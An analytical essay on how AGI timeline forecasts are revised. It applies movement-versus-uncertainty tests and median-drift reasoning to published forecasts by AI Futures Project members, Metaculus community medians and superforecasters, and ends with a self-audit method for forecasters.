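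The analysis covered the 3,408 volunteers with enough data, who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their growing certainty justified. Random reporting errors would have had to be implausibly large to explain this, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. Excess movement was also a fairly stable personal trait. Among the more active forecasters, its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

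*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. AI news is mostly weak evidence, such as one more benchmark score, and only occasionally strong evidence. If the finding carries over, forecasters will change their forecasts too much in ordinary weeks and too little when something important happens. These two errors can partly cancel in the movement test, so it helps to look at responses to weak and strong evidence separately.

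### Why median dates drift

Most published AGI forecasts give a median date instead of a probability, and the balancing rule doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster thinks the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, and puts the median ten years away, in January 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2027, the median is still ten years away, in January 2037. This shift doesn't mean there was an error in the forecast. There was a 6.7% chance that AGI would arrive during the year, and its absence lowers the probability of AGI by January 2036 from 50% to 46.4%. The probabilities balance (6.7% of 100% plus 93.3% of 46.4% is 50%), but the median date moves about four months later when averaged over both outcomes.

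The size of the drift depends on how the forecaster's probability is spread over time:

years the median moves per uneventful year ≈ chance of AGI this year / yearly chance around the median date

Both chances assume that AGI hasn't arrived before then. Someone who sees a 2% chance this year and an 8% chance in the median year should move their median about three months later for each uneventful year. Someone who thinks the present boom is the best opportunity, and sees a 10% chance this year but 5% per year later on, should move it about two years later. So an AGI date that moves back by up to a year each year isn't, by itself, evidence that progress has been disappointing or that the forecaster keeps making excuses.

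The movement test doesn't work for dates either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, can be very likely for a consistent forecaster if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough. The squared revisions to an expected value should, on average, add up to the fall in variance. A forecast of AGI with a standard deviation of ten years has a variance of 100, and revisions of two, three and two years account for only 17 of that. Variance can also rise for a time. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty about the date of the Automated Coder should shrink on average over the coming year, but might well grow if that date came to look later, because the probability would spread over more years.

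Medians also exaggerate changes of mind about distant events. Between 2018 and early 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2050, but he had actually recorded a rise from 30% to 40% in the probability of human-level AI by 2040. Where possible, we should compare probabilities for a fixed date.

### The published dates

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have an unusually complete forecasting record. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI up to January 2026, and in April 2026 both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier. The group now defines AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

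| As of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most other people who published more than one date followed a similar pattern. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were among those who moved theirs later, and Benjamin Todd was a rare exception. Those who revised their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

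Lifland's revisions up to April 2025 look like underreaction. Five in a row, counting one in mid-2024, were towards earlier dates. If each had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. The change in Lifland's probabilities is weaker evidence of underreaction. Lifland gave transformative AI by 2036 a little over 10% in 2021 and about 20% in July 2022, and by mid-2024 had a median of 2035 for AGI, which implies slightly over 50% by 2036. Ignoring the change of definition, a consistent forecaster at 10% has up to a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%.

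The reversal in 2025 and 2026 could instead be a sign of over-reaction. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025. The passing of time alone could explain this only if AGI had been over three times as likely to arrive in 2025 as in a year around the median date, which hardly anyone believed. So most of the change came from new evidence or new thinking, and some of it was reversed within months. Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts followed the same course and are easier to test, because they give probabilities for a fixed date. His chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and back to about 26%. The movement is 0.022 and uncertainty rose by 0.005, so movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty by 0.027. But a consistent forecaster could have up to a 51% chance of making those two moves, so they are no evidence of a fault.

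These forecasters aren't independent, so adding their revisions together doesn't show that forecasters as a group swing too much. In August 2025, Kokotajlo announced a later date the day after a conversation with Greenblatt, and Lifland attributes the mid-2024 revision partly to spending time with people who had shorter timelines. People are also more likely to publish a forecast when it has changed. And anyone who collects dates from different people has to decide which definitions of AGI are close enough to compare.

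Careless comparisons can make a forecast seem to have been revised when it wasn't. In early 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had delayed its forecast, but they had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of a new one. A subtler change came in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they hadn't been clear about whether earlier forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts did, but the forecasters had given the possibility little thought, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. From then on, all the forecasts assumed no slowdown.

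### The Metaculus medians

Metaculus provides a longer series with more participants. The series covers two user-written questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). Many of the early figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

| As of | Weakly general AI | General AI |
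|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet asked |
| About a year before the 2023 figures | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| By February 2025 | No figure | April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The dates fell by 17 and 26 years in about a year, and people wondered whether they would keep falling. A straight line through the medians for general AI dropped 5.5 years per calendar year, so the median would have matched the current date on October 9, 2025. On a line starting in 2022, this would have happened by October 31, 2023. In mid-October 2025, the median was still eight years away. Forecasters who could see that the crowd's date would keep falling should have moved to the lower date at once,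 so a past trend in forecasts is a poor guide to the next revision.

The number of people who had answered the weaker question grew from about 20 at first to 747 in the 2023 figures and about 1,800 by mid-2026. A median can move because newcomers disagree with earlier forecasters, even if nobody changes their mind, and it can stay still because many people never return to update. The 17-year fall therefore can't show how far any one person's forecast moved, so the movement test doesn't apply to it.

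Since 2023, the weaker question's median has moved about 20 months later in a little over three years, or roughly half a year per year. We would expect this drift from someone who thought AI was about half as likely to meet the criteria in a year now as in a year near the median date. The drift is compatible with rapid progress, especially because the criteria include tests that people may not bother to run.

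The forecast for general AI moved about three and a half years later between early 2025 and mid-October, then nearly three years earlier by mid-2026. Some of this movement is noise, since within two weeks in October 2025 one question's median moved two months later while the other's moved four months earlier. But the later shift to earlier dates probably reflects a change of view. Between late October and mid-2026, the date by which forecasters gave general AI a 75% chance moved nearly nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036, while the 25% date moved only about seven months, to March 2028. Forecasters, or the newer ones among them, had mostly come to think very slow progress was less likely. The median in mid-2026 was only about a year earlier than in 2023, but the remaining wait had fallen from over eight years to a little over four.

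### A self-audit

Forecasters can check themselves much more thoroughly than outsiders can check them, because they can record their conditional forecasts for each milestone before anyone knows the result. Carlsmith's essay suggests that they also imagine, in some detail, AI reaching the milestone and ask themselves what forecast they would give that day.

After the result, forecasters should compare their actual revision with the one they planned. Someone who planned to go from 30% to 44% but went to 60% may have learned something the plan didn't cover, such as that AI succeeded very early or that a general model did it. They should write down what it was. If they can't name anything, either the planned revision was too small or they got carried away by the excitement of the day. Failing to revise a forecast is just as informative. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write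 simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they changed that to 2025, although, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, AI could arguably do it already.

The last check is for one-sided surprises. If a forecaster's medians are sound, about half of the milestones should arrive early. If the milestones were independent, the chance of eight or more out of ten arriving early would be about 5%. Under the shared-speed model, with equal uncertainty about pace and task, the chance is 27%, because a wrong guess about the general pace shifts all the arrivals in the same direction. A single one-sided batch is therefore a reason to correct the estimated pace, but it doesn't prove that the forecaster reasons badly.

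The next batch of forecasts is better evidence, because surprises on the same side again suggest that the correction was too small, and surprises on the other side suggest that it was too large. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in their 2022 forecasts, and Todd found that they did so again over the 18 months to October 2026. This looks like underreaction, although the participants weren't all the same. Todd had also written down in March 2025 what existing trends implied for the end of 2026, and so could see that those numbers were too low as well. Ajeya Cotra's time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 seem to have been first too low and then too high.
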